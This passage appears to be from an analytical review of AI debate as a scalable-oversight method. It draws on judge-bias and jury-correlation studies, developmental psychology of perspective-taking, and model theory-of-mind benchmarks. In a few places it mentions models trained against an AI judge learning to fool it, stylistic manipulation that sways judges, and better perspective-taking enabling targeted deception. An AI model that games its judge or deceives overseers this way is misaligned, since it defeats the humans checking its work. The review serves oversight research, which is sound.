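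The design gave the techniques a good chance of working. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, so the opponent never had the chance to point out a fallacy or explain the jargon, and debate relies on such replies. The 8.6 points show that style can move a verdict when nobody comments on it, but a fairer test would let the opponent respond.

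AI judges have biases of their own. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judges were less biased, but one of the stronger ones, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Elasky and colleagues found that in 14 of the 20 conditions they reviewed, at least 70% of the judge's mistakes were cases of accepting a wrong answer. Models trained against an AI judge learn to fool it, although adding an opponent reduced this in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues (2026).

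Researchers can correct for a bias they know about, for instance by showing the judge each debate in both orders. Proponents of debate also have a theoretical proposal for handling errors they can't locate. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* concedes that systematic human error is a weak point for debate, and assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, say 1%. One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a claim is true. The other, Bob, may overwrite the human answers to any questions, up to 1% of the total. If a false claim looks true only because of human errors, Bob can overwrite those answers. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any such overwriting.

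How often people are wrong across "all questions" depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer them towards strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. UK AISI accepts that, in that case, a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make the protocol safe.

### What correlation does to a jury

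As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes putting each debate before a jury of people. This helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if they share a bias, pooling their votes can amplify it. If five independent jurors each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 83.7% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 30% on some kind of question, the majority will be right on only 16.3% of such questions.

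Most sets of questions contain some of each kind, and Yang and colleagues use a formula for such mixtures. Each question has its own probability q that a juror gets it right. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution with parameters α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where p is the accuracy of a single juror and s = 1/ρ − 1. The correlation ρ is close to 0 when all questions are about equally hard, and close to 1 when the jurors are nearly always right or wrong together. For five jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives these results:

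| Correlation ρ | Majority right | Jury unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 17% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 74.4% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 70.6% | 74% | 76% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 96% | 71% |

At a correlation of 0.7, five jurors are only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than one. Their agreement is also much weaker evidence than agreement among independent jurors. Five independent jurors rarely all agree, but they are almost certainly right when they do. The correlated jury is unanimous about three-quarters of the time, and about a quarter of its unanimous verdicts are wrong.

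Votes in a jury made from one language model are at least this correlated. Yang and colleagues sampled the same model several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons between two answers. The correlation between votes was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The formula's prediction was within two percentage points of the observed accuracy for every such jury, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine.

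Mixing different models has limited benefit. Mixed juries in the same study also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

These measurements are stronger evidence against juries of language models than against Voudouris's proposal, which is for human jurors. People with different backgrounds may share fewer errors than copies of one model. In experiments by Carro and colleagues (2026), group votes by people were significantly more accurate after a debate than before it, but group votes by language models were not.

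### Debaters that share a blind spot

A judge cannot weigh an objection that neither debater raises, and two copies of one model may miss the same flaw. Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems, and sometimes both answers were wrong. In those cases, judges tended to endorse arguments that sounded plausible, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so.

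Proponents can avoid this by having the two sides argue for and against a single answer, so that one side must be defending the truth. But the debater on the true side may not believe what it is saying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a debater that believes a false answer isn't lying, and may argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the truth.

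To study belief separately from truth, the study used questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Four models answered each question five times, then answered a reworded version. The study kept the 145 questions on which no model's view changed with the rewording. The models then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues (2025) take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It also supports the sceptics' case, because an advantage for sincere belief favours the true answer only when the belief is correct. If both debaters have learnt the same falsehood, the one assigned to defend it has the advantage.

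The more persuasive arguments weren't better by every measure. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's own belief, it rated the arguments against the belief higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. When debaters could choose a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, they tended to choose the judge's side over their own. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker, whatever its position.

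Two different models debating should expose more errors than two copies of the same model. The shared mistakes in *SLMJury* suggest that this benefit would be limited, since models from different developers can miss the same errors.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing, and reported holding its view more strongly afterwards. They called this biased assimilation. A debate judge also hears a case for each side, so a judge who starts with a false belief may come away more sure of it.

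Later experiments with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs, and by 4.7% among sceptical judges who had misjudged the claims at first. Both groups moved towards the truth, whereas biased assimilation would have driven them apart. However, the sceptical judges, who most needed correcting, seem to have gained less.

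One AI judge behaved more like the people in the 1979 experiment. Carro and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic, then gave it debates about specific claims. After it read the debates, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. The judge was also told to revise its view if the reasons were strong enough, so it may have been reconciling conflicting instructions. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief.

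## The case that objectivity develops through disagreement with others

Proponents and sceptics of judged debate both take the judge's abilities as given and ask which debater will win. Some developmental psychologists ask how a person becomes able to weigh opposing views in the first place. They argue that children learn this by repeatedly meeting people who see the same thing differently. A child comes to treat their own view as one of several, and eventually asks which view is right.

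If this also held for AI systems, debate could change the debaters as well as inform a verdict, so that after enough arguing a model would look for weak points in its own answers. Whether the comparison holds depends on what disagreement does for children, and the theories differ on that.

### Learning that one's own view is a view

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called a child's starting point egocentrism. In *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks*, Piaget (1962) explained that he meant a failure to distinguish one's own point of view from other possible ones, not self-importance. Adults do this too, as when a new lecturer's first classes are incomprehensible because he forgets that the students don't yet know what he knows. Piaget's term for getting past egocentrism is decentration, a shift of mental perspective away from oneself.

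Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder used the three-mountains task to test whether children can work out what someone else sees. A child and a doll sit on opposite sides of a table with a model of three mountains on it. In the version that Online Learning College's *Piaget and Inhelder* describes, the mountains have different colours, and one has snow on top, one a house and one a cross. The experimenter shows the child pictures of the model from several sides and asks which one shows what the doll sees. The child only has to point, so, as Piaget (1955) noted, trouble with words can't explain a wrong answer. According to Macmillan's *Piaget's three-mountains task*, most children under six choose the picture of their own view.

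These children may know that the doll sees something different but be unable to work out what it sees, because the task also requires them to rotate a complicated scene in their heads. According to Allen's *Three Mountain Task*, research since the 1970s has found that young children's performance depends on the situation. In 1975, for example, Helene Borke let three- and four-year-olds turn a copy of the scene until it matched what the puppet Grover could see. Most of their answers were right when the scenes were made of familiar toys.

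The American psychologist John Flavell separated two levels of the ability to take another person's visual perspective. At Level 1, a child can work out whether someone else sees an object, and at Level 2, how the object looks to that person. To test Level 1, an experimenter holds up a card with a cat on one side and a dog on the other, so that the child sees the cat, and asks which animal the experimenter sees. To test Level 2, the experimenter lays a picture of a turtle flat on the table, the right way up for the child and upside down for the experimenter, and asks how the turtle looks from the experimenter's side. Most three-year-olds pass the first test, but many fail the second.

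In 1983 Flavell, Eleanor Flavell and Frances Green studied a similar problem with only one observer. They let children squeeze a sponge that looked like a rock, then asked what it looked like right now and what it really was. The right answers are "a rock" and "a sponge". Three-year-olds tended to give the same answer to both questions. Once they knew the object was a sponge, they often said it looked like one too. Older preschoolers did much better. A child who gives both answers can hold an impression while rejecting it, which is about the simplest form of self-criticism.

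### From conversation to private thought

Piaget (1955) argued in *The Construction of Reality in the Child* that adjusting to others' viewpoints makes a person's thinking objective by placing it within a whole set of perspectives. He thought children learn to do this by cooperating with other people. He saw that children under about seven, who couldn't yet do this, played marbles without coordinating the rules. Each child played separately and everybody won, so they had nothing to disagree about.

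The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky went further, and argued that higher mental functions appear first between people and only then within the child, a process called internalisation. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counting, which children first do aloud with an adult's help and later do in their heads without help. Vygotsky also observed that young children talk to themselves more when something blocks what they are doing, and less once silent inner speech begins to form. He concluded that talking to themselves aloud turns into inner speech. If self-criticism develops in the same way, people learn to question their own answers by internalising arguments they first had with others.

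When Piaget read Vygotsky's book some 25 years after its publication, he accepted the hypothesis about inner speech but still thought that Vygotsky had underestimated egocentrism as an obstacle. If one child wrongly assumes that another thinks as they do and never notices the difference, the two are in contact, but Piaget denied that they are cooperating intellectually. By that standard, two AI agents can exchange many messages without cooperating if neither takes in the other's objection.

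Piaget also doubted that children always acquire new concepts from an adult's teaching. He thought teaching could hold a child back if it came too early or didn't fit what the child had already worked out. The two theories therefore suggest different partners for a learner. Vygotsky's examples favour someone more capable who can guide the child, while Piaget put more weight on the child's own effort to reconcile conflicting views.

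A child who has learnt to anticipate a particular friend's objections may still share that friend's mistakes. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead described a wider audience, the "generalized other". He argued that a player in a team game has to keep in mind how all the others will respond, and so learns to see their own actions as the team would. In *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality*, the psychologist Tomasello (2019) gives the example of a lawyer who knows her role by imagining how people in general see her in it.

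### A view that belongs to nobody in particular

Michael Tomasello's book *Becoming Human* (2019) combines these ideas in one account of development. According to Peaceful Science's summary of the book, children begin at around nine months to act with another person, usually an adult who cares for them, as a "we". At around three years, the "we" grows to include their whole culture. Tomasello calls this collective intentionality. Children of this age learn both from adults with authority and from peers without it. By six or seven, they take responsibility for keeping their own beliefs in line with cultural norms.

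The first step toward objectivity depends on joint attention. When a baby and her father both look at a dog, and each knows that the other is looking, they share an object and see it from different places. Without the shared object, they would just perceive different things. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) report that, on Tomasello's account, apes can track what others see and know but don't combine a joint goal with separate roles and perspectives.

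The two perspectives also have to be present at once. A child who sees a thing in her own way while imagining how her partner sees it has two descriptions of one object, and must work out how both can apply. A chimpanzee that sees a banana from one angle and later from another has no such conflict to resolve. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that joint activities lead the people who take part in them to form mental representations that are "perspectival and dialogical", meaning they include more than one point of view.

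Conversation then forces children to resolve some of these conflicts. From about two and a half, children take turns commenting on a shared topic. If one child says that the cat is sick and another says it isn't, they can't both be right. To make sense of the dispute, a child needs the idea that the cat either is or isn't sick, whatever either of them thinks. Tomasello calls this an objective perspective, and regards it as necessary for understanding that somebody can have a false belief. The sponge task tests for the same perspective, using a conflict between what a child sees and what the child feels by touch instead of one between two speakers.

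Köymen and Tomasello (2020), in *The Early Ontogeny of Reason Giving*, propose that preschoolers learn to justify their beliefs mainly by solving problems with peers. A peer has no authority to settle a disagreement, so the child has to offer a reason the peer will accept. *The Ontogenetic Foundations of Epistemic Norms* (2020) extends the argument to science, where researchers must distinguish their own perspective from reality and justify their claims to others.

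Some of the best evidence comes from comparing children with chimpanzees. In a 2012 experiment by Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello, pairs of three-year-olds played a game with two complementary roles. Children who had already played role A with another partner were better at role B than children who had never played. Chimpanzees who had played role A showed no such advantage. This suggests that the children had understood something about their partner's role while playing their own.

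It doesn't show that disagreement caused the understanding. Children gain language, memory and self-control at the same ages, and any of these might help with a false-belief task. Some researchers also claim that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, which would rule out spoken arguments as the source of that understanding. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the findings conflict, and most researchers still place theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, in the preschool years.

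The children in Tomasello's account also want to solve the problem together, whereas in judged debate one side can win only if the other loses. He does allow for competition within a cooperative framework, as when two boxers try to beat each other but both accept the rules of boxing. Debaters could compete in the same way if they accepted rules under which the better argument wins. But training against a judge rewards a model for following such rules only to the extent that the judge enforces them.

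### Whether a lone reasoner can do it

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed a different account in 2011 and developed it in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). According to their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to assess what others say. Speakers look for reasons that support their own side and don't check them very hard. Listeners are more demanding, because accepting a bad argument could harm them. Mercier and Sperber regard this as an efficient division of labour, in which each person looks for one side's reasons and leaves the other person to find the faults.

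Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested part of the theory in 2016. Participants answered reasoning problems and wrote down their reasons. They then assessed what they believed were other people's answers and arguments on the same problems. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented participants' own argument as somebody else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong argument were able to find its flaw, but they hadn't looked for it when they knew the argument was theirs.

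The two accounts differ most about people who reason alone. Suppose a student writes the flawed proof that 12 divides n whenever it divides n². She has spent a year in a mathematics club whose members look for flaws in one another's proofs. On the developmental account, she should by now raise their objections herself and try n = 6 before anyone suggests it. Mercier and Sperber would expect her mostly to think of more reasons why the proof works, and to find the flaw much more easily if another student had written it.

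Both accounts imply that she will do better with a real opponent than without one, so an experiment that only compares groups with individuals can't distinguish between them. A better experiment would have some people practise arguing with others while a second group practised alone for the same time, then test everyone alone on new problems.

This is a difference of degree, since Mercier and Sperber accept that people can prepare for objections when they expect a critical audience. But it matters for AI, because developers could use debate in training and leave it out afterwards, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, if the developmental account also applied to models. If models are more like the people in the 2016 experiment, they will still need a critic after training.

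### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) that evidence supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions. Even good critics may not notice, and so may not question, an assumption they all share. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities, which are more objective the better they expose their assumptions to criticism.

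The table compares her four conditions with a common form of judged debate, in which the solver and critic are copies of one model and the judge is also a model.

| Longino's condition | How the debate compares |
|---|---|
| The community has recognised places for criticism | It meets this, because the critic always gets a turn |
| Beliefs change in response to criticism | It meets this in part. The judge can change its verdict, but a solver with an assigned answer can't concede |
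| Critics can appeal to shared, public standards | It meets this in part. The judge has written instructions, but nobody can see exactly how a model applies them |
| Members have equal intellectual authority, tempered by differences in expertise | It mostly fails. The debaters get equal turns, but neither can dispute the verdict |

The fourth condition matters to Longino partly because a community that ignores some of its members loses their criticisms. Two copies of one model could have equal authority and still miss the same assumption, so giving them equal turns doesn't provide the range of criticism she wants from equality.

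Group discussion does better on the second and fourth conditions, since every agent can revise its answer and none has the last word. It does worse on the third if it ends in a vote, because a vote counts answers without applying any standard to the reasons for them. Longino's conditions also describe lasting communities, where colleagues can remember a faulty assumption once a scientist has exposed it, but a debate between two models normally passes nothing on to the next pair.

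### What carries over to a language model

Piaget and Tomasello have in mind a partner who sees something that the child can't see from where she is. In the three-mountains task, for example, the doll sits in a different place from the child. Two copies of a model that argue opposite sides, however, have had the same training and usually read the same text, so they differ only in their instructions. Instructing a copy to attack an answer may still be useful, because it can make the copy produce reasons that it would otherwise have left out. This is the division of labour that Mercier and Sperber describe.

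Experimenters can create such differences by giving each copy different documents or by using models from different developers, though those models share many mistakes too. Different documents give the copies different information, which corresponds roughly to Flavell's Level 1. It is less clear whether the documents also lead the copies to interpret the same information differently.

A second difference between a child and a language model is that an argument can change the child permanently. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which in ordinary use stay fixed during a conversation. If a critic points out that 12 isn't prime, the objection stays in the text the model is reading and can improve its later answers in that conversation. The model starts a new conversation without the objection, unless somebody has saved a note for it to read.

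Lasting development would therefore have to happen in training. The nearest equivalent of internalisation would be to train a model with a critic and then test whether it finds its own errors without the critic. Kovač and colleagues recommend that AI researchers borrow the psychologist Jerome Bruner's idea of scaffolding, in which a caretaker gradually helps a child less and asks more of them. A critic could likewise object less often as training went on.

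Such training would still give the solver less specific feedback than a child gets. A child who loses an argument usually hears why. In reinforcement learning, a solver that loses gets a low score, which doesn't show which of the critic's objections persuaded the judge. Over many debates, the solver may learn to avoid the error or to phrase it more persuasively.

Finally, a model may concede a point to please its partner. Children do this too, and Piaget worried that they accept what adults tell them out of respect, without understanding it. A new problem might show whether the model understood the objection. If it has conceded that the claim about 12 is false, the experimenter can ask whether 8 divides n whenever it divides n², and whether 10 does. The answer is no for 8, which divides 4² = 16 but not 4, and yes for 10, because if 2 and 5 both divide n², they both divide n.

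A model that understands the objection should accept the claim for 10 and reject it for 8. A model that has only learnt that its critic dislikes such claims would reject both, and so would one that has learnt the crude rule that the claim fails for any number that isn't prime. The test needs a comparison with copies that never heard the objection, since they might get both right anyway.

### How models do on perspective-taking tests

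Many tests of theory of mind ask a model about characters in a short story. In a survey published in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Hieu Minh Nguyen found that models matched adults on some standard tasks but struggled when researchers made simple changes to the examples. One likely reason is that training data contain many similar stories, so a model can often answer without working out what each character knows.

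Perspective-taking is harder to fake when the test uses pictures. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models with new versions of two tasks from research on people. In the first, the model sees a picture of a room from above, with a person in it and a symbol, such as a 6, on the floor. The Level 1 question is whether the person can see the symbol. The Level 2 question is what the symbol looks like to them. For example, a 6 looks like a 9 from the opposite side.

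GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the Level 2 question was 82% when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer and 7% when the person faced nearly the opposite way. It seems to have usually reported its own view, as young children do with the mountains. By contrast, o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering, did best when the two views were nearly the same or nearly opposite, and worse in between. Prunty and colleagues think these models used a shortcut, such as turning every 6 into a 9, instead of rotating the scene.

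Some of the errors may come from misreading the images. The models had such trouble telling which way the person was facing that the researchers added an arrow. The second task, the Director Task, therefore also presents the scene as text. The model faces a grid of objects, and a director on the far side asks for one of them. Some cells have an opaque back, so the director can't see what is in them. If he asks for the leftmost star, the model has to ignore any star that he can't see and account for the fact that his left is its right. The models scored higher on the text version but showed the same pattern of errors.

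| Model | Correct when no hidden object fits the request | Correct when a hidden object also fits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 66% | 17% |
| o3 | 97% | 37% |

These figures are for requests that used a position, such as "leftmost" or "topmost", from the director's point of view. The model o3 could clearly do the task, but it often failed to set aside what only it knew. Its accuracy fell much less, from 85% to 77%, when it had to swap left and right. OpenAI has released much stronger models since these four, so the scores describe one generation of models and don't establish a limit.

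*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5.4, use what they know about a partner. Agents in a simulated house each have private information and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another agent can reach it. The agents pass if the house ends up in the right state. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what the others know, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information.

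In the headline result, the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average on the harder half of the tasks but completed 0% of those tasks. The 45% is an average over single attempts, while a task counted as completed only if the agents succeeded in all three attempts. The table uses single attempts for both measures and leaves out three models that had missing runs.

| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: questions right | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: questions right |
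|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, models still answered questions much better than they acted. On the standard tasks, only o3 did so, and both Gemini models acted better than they answered. The researchers also generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed, which makes low completion rates likely. The results are therefore weak evidence that models in general know what their partners believe but can't use that knowledge.

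Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the individual failures and attributed 37 to problems with sharing and using knowledge. In one, an agent sent the number of the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object in the wrong place and used up their messages. A debater with a word limit faces a similar task, since it must work out what the judge doesn't know and say that first. Some honest debaters in the 2024 story experiments failed similarly when they overlooked a decisive quote.

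Piaget wrote that the art of discussion consists mainly in taking up one's partner's point of view in order to convince him on his own ground. A model that got better at this would not necessarily be more honest. An honest debater needs the skill to explain a flaw to a judge, but a dishonest one can use it to work out which flaws the judge will miss. Nguyen's survey lists more targeted deception among the risks of better theory of mind in language models.

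## Does an opposing argument help a weaker judge?

An opponent is most useful when it can point to something the judge would otherwise miss. Debate has helped fairly reliably in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. It has helped only sometimes when the judge could see everything and the debaters' only advantage was being more capable. None of the experiments in this section trained the debating models to win.

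### Texts that the judge can't read

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long passages. In 2023, however, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported that judges who couldn't read the source text did better after a debate than after consultancy. In 2024 *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* extended this result to debates between language models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that people who judged those debates reached up to 88% accuracy. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

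In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about pictures, and found smaller gains over consultancy. When there was no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. Carro and colleagues note that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

Hiding the text from the judge makes the task unusual, because debate can help just by finding the relevant passage. A judge who can't read a story has almost nothing to go on when asked whether a character knew about a theft, so one genuine quotation in which she mentions it may settle the question. In the flawed proof that 12 divides n whenever it divides n², the judge can see every line and goes wrong because the bad step looks sound. Success at finding passages doesn't show that debate would help a judge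 spot that step.

Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks once judges can read the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from debaters finding evidence. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, add that even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a sufficiently sophisticated lie. Still, hiding the passage from judges imitates one real difficulty. Someone who asks an AI system about 10,000 pages of company records has the documents but not the time to read them, and needs a debater to find the relevant page.

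### Programs and puzzles in full view

Elasky and colleagues showed the judge, a weaker model, the whole problem and answer. They used 976 programming contest problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. The study compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

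The gains in the table are in points of macro-F1, which weights verdicts on right and wrong answers equally. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had done some checking of its own.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debate compared with consultancy | One critique compared with the answer alone | Verdicts checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% → 98% |
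| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. In the bottom two rows, the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to three to five points, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the gains in the top three.

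Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. Based on the published counts, Opus 4.5 accepted about 70% of wrong answers after consultancy and 47% after debate. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 49% to 22%, and the larger Qwen judge's fell from about 60% to 33%. These are big improvements, but a judge that still accepts between a fifth and a half of wrong answers would often reward a model in training for giving them.

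In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic marked answers more accurately than the judge did when the judge saw only the answer. With gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and with the smallest judge the two were about level. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough to make debate help.

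The judges also used the critic differently. In one contest problem, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. When the Qwen judge saw the program alone, it reran the sample inputs, which all worked, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then tried three nodes with a requested total of 3, found that the subtree sizes added up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

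The gpt-oss judge checked less carefully. On another problem, the critic found that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0 that the program didn't have, and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were missing in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Both may just reflect how capable the models are. Claude Opus labeled which verdicts counted as checked, and nobody compared its labels with a person's.

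### How much depends on the judge

The researchers judged the Qwen code debates again with a stronger judge, the same 122B model as the debaters, and with simpler instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the solver's defence and to work through an example of its own. The table shows macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
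|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Debate's lead over consultancy falls from 14.0 points in the top row to 1.9 in the bottom row, where it is no longer statistically significant. Nearly all of the change comes from higher consultancy scores. The original instructions made the smaller judge reject right answers too often when it had only the solver's argument. About half of the headline gain therefore came from instructions that weakened consultancy, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the sounder estimate for this pairing. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there may also be too high.

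The scores in the one-critique column are nearly the same for every judge. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critique was within three points of the critic's own score, so a judge that simply copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Copying is harmless when the critic is trying to be accurate, but a judge needs to catch a critic that isn't. No critic in this experiment had to defend a false position, so the results don't show whether the judges could do that.

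The judges didn't gain just from having more to read. When two consultants each defended their own answer, the larger Qwen judge's score rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the smallest judge's score fell by 5.6 points.

Errors in the answer key can distort such experiments too. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, judges accepted 90% of the answers counted as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark and found at least one flaw in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. In one task, the instructions implied a series of ten dates but the test required nine, so a judge who accepted a program that followed the instructions was counted as fooled.

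### People who already hold a view

A human judge may know much less about a subject than the debaters, and may be mistaken about it from the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people assessed claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them. The debaters could quote from reference sources, so part of their advantage was again access to evidence.

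Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The abstract's figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones are differences between debate and consultancy. Compared with their starting accuracy, mainstream judges gained 6.9 points from debate and sceptical judges gained 7.0, so these results give no sign that debate worked less well for sceptics. The gap between the groups comes from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by about 7.5 points and raised sceptical judges' accuracy by 5.0.

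The consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time, and many judges followed it either way. According to the published counts, 84% of verdicts were right after a consultant defended the right answer, and 37% after a consultant defended the wrong one. If those rates held, judges advised by a consultant that was right 70% of the time would do as well as judges did with the debates. The experiment shows that two opposing advisers are better than one who is as likely to be wrong as right, but not that they are better than a single model that gives its own best answer.

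Debate most clearly helped judges who were right at first to keep their answers. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Debate was not reliably better at correcting wrong answers. Among the judges who were most confident at the start, consultancy corrected 41.9% of wrong answers and debate corrected 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

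Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates than after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Read as probabilities, the judges' confidence ratings scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than always answering 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

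### From 41% to 58%

In 2026 Carro and colleagues studied people's judgements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as black holes, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants held a false general belief about their subject, for example that nobody has ever taken a picture of a black hole. Each participant chose between two statements on a narrower point, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

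Two of the groups later discussed the debate, either with other people or with two AI models. They also gave a verdict before that discussion, so the table can compare all the groups at the same stage.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
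| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Debate, before discussion with AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| The three debate groups together | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 17.9% | 7.7% |

The main result comes from the 92 people who only read a debate. Of these, 19 changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 changed the other way. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

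However, the 45 people with a false belief started below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers wrote the false statements to fit the false general beliefs, and only 20% of these people picked the right statement before the debate. Even after the debate, only 44.4% did. This increase accounts for 11 of the 15 additional right answers.

The final 57.6% is also compatible with guessing, since with 92 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The consultancy group had less room to improve because it started ten points higher and included fewer people with false beliefs. It finished nine points lower, but a difference that size between groups this small could easily be chance. Its consultants also argued for the false statement half the time, which pulls a trusting judge's accuracy towards 50%.

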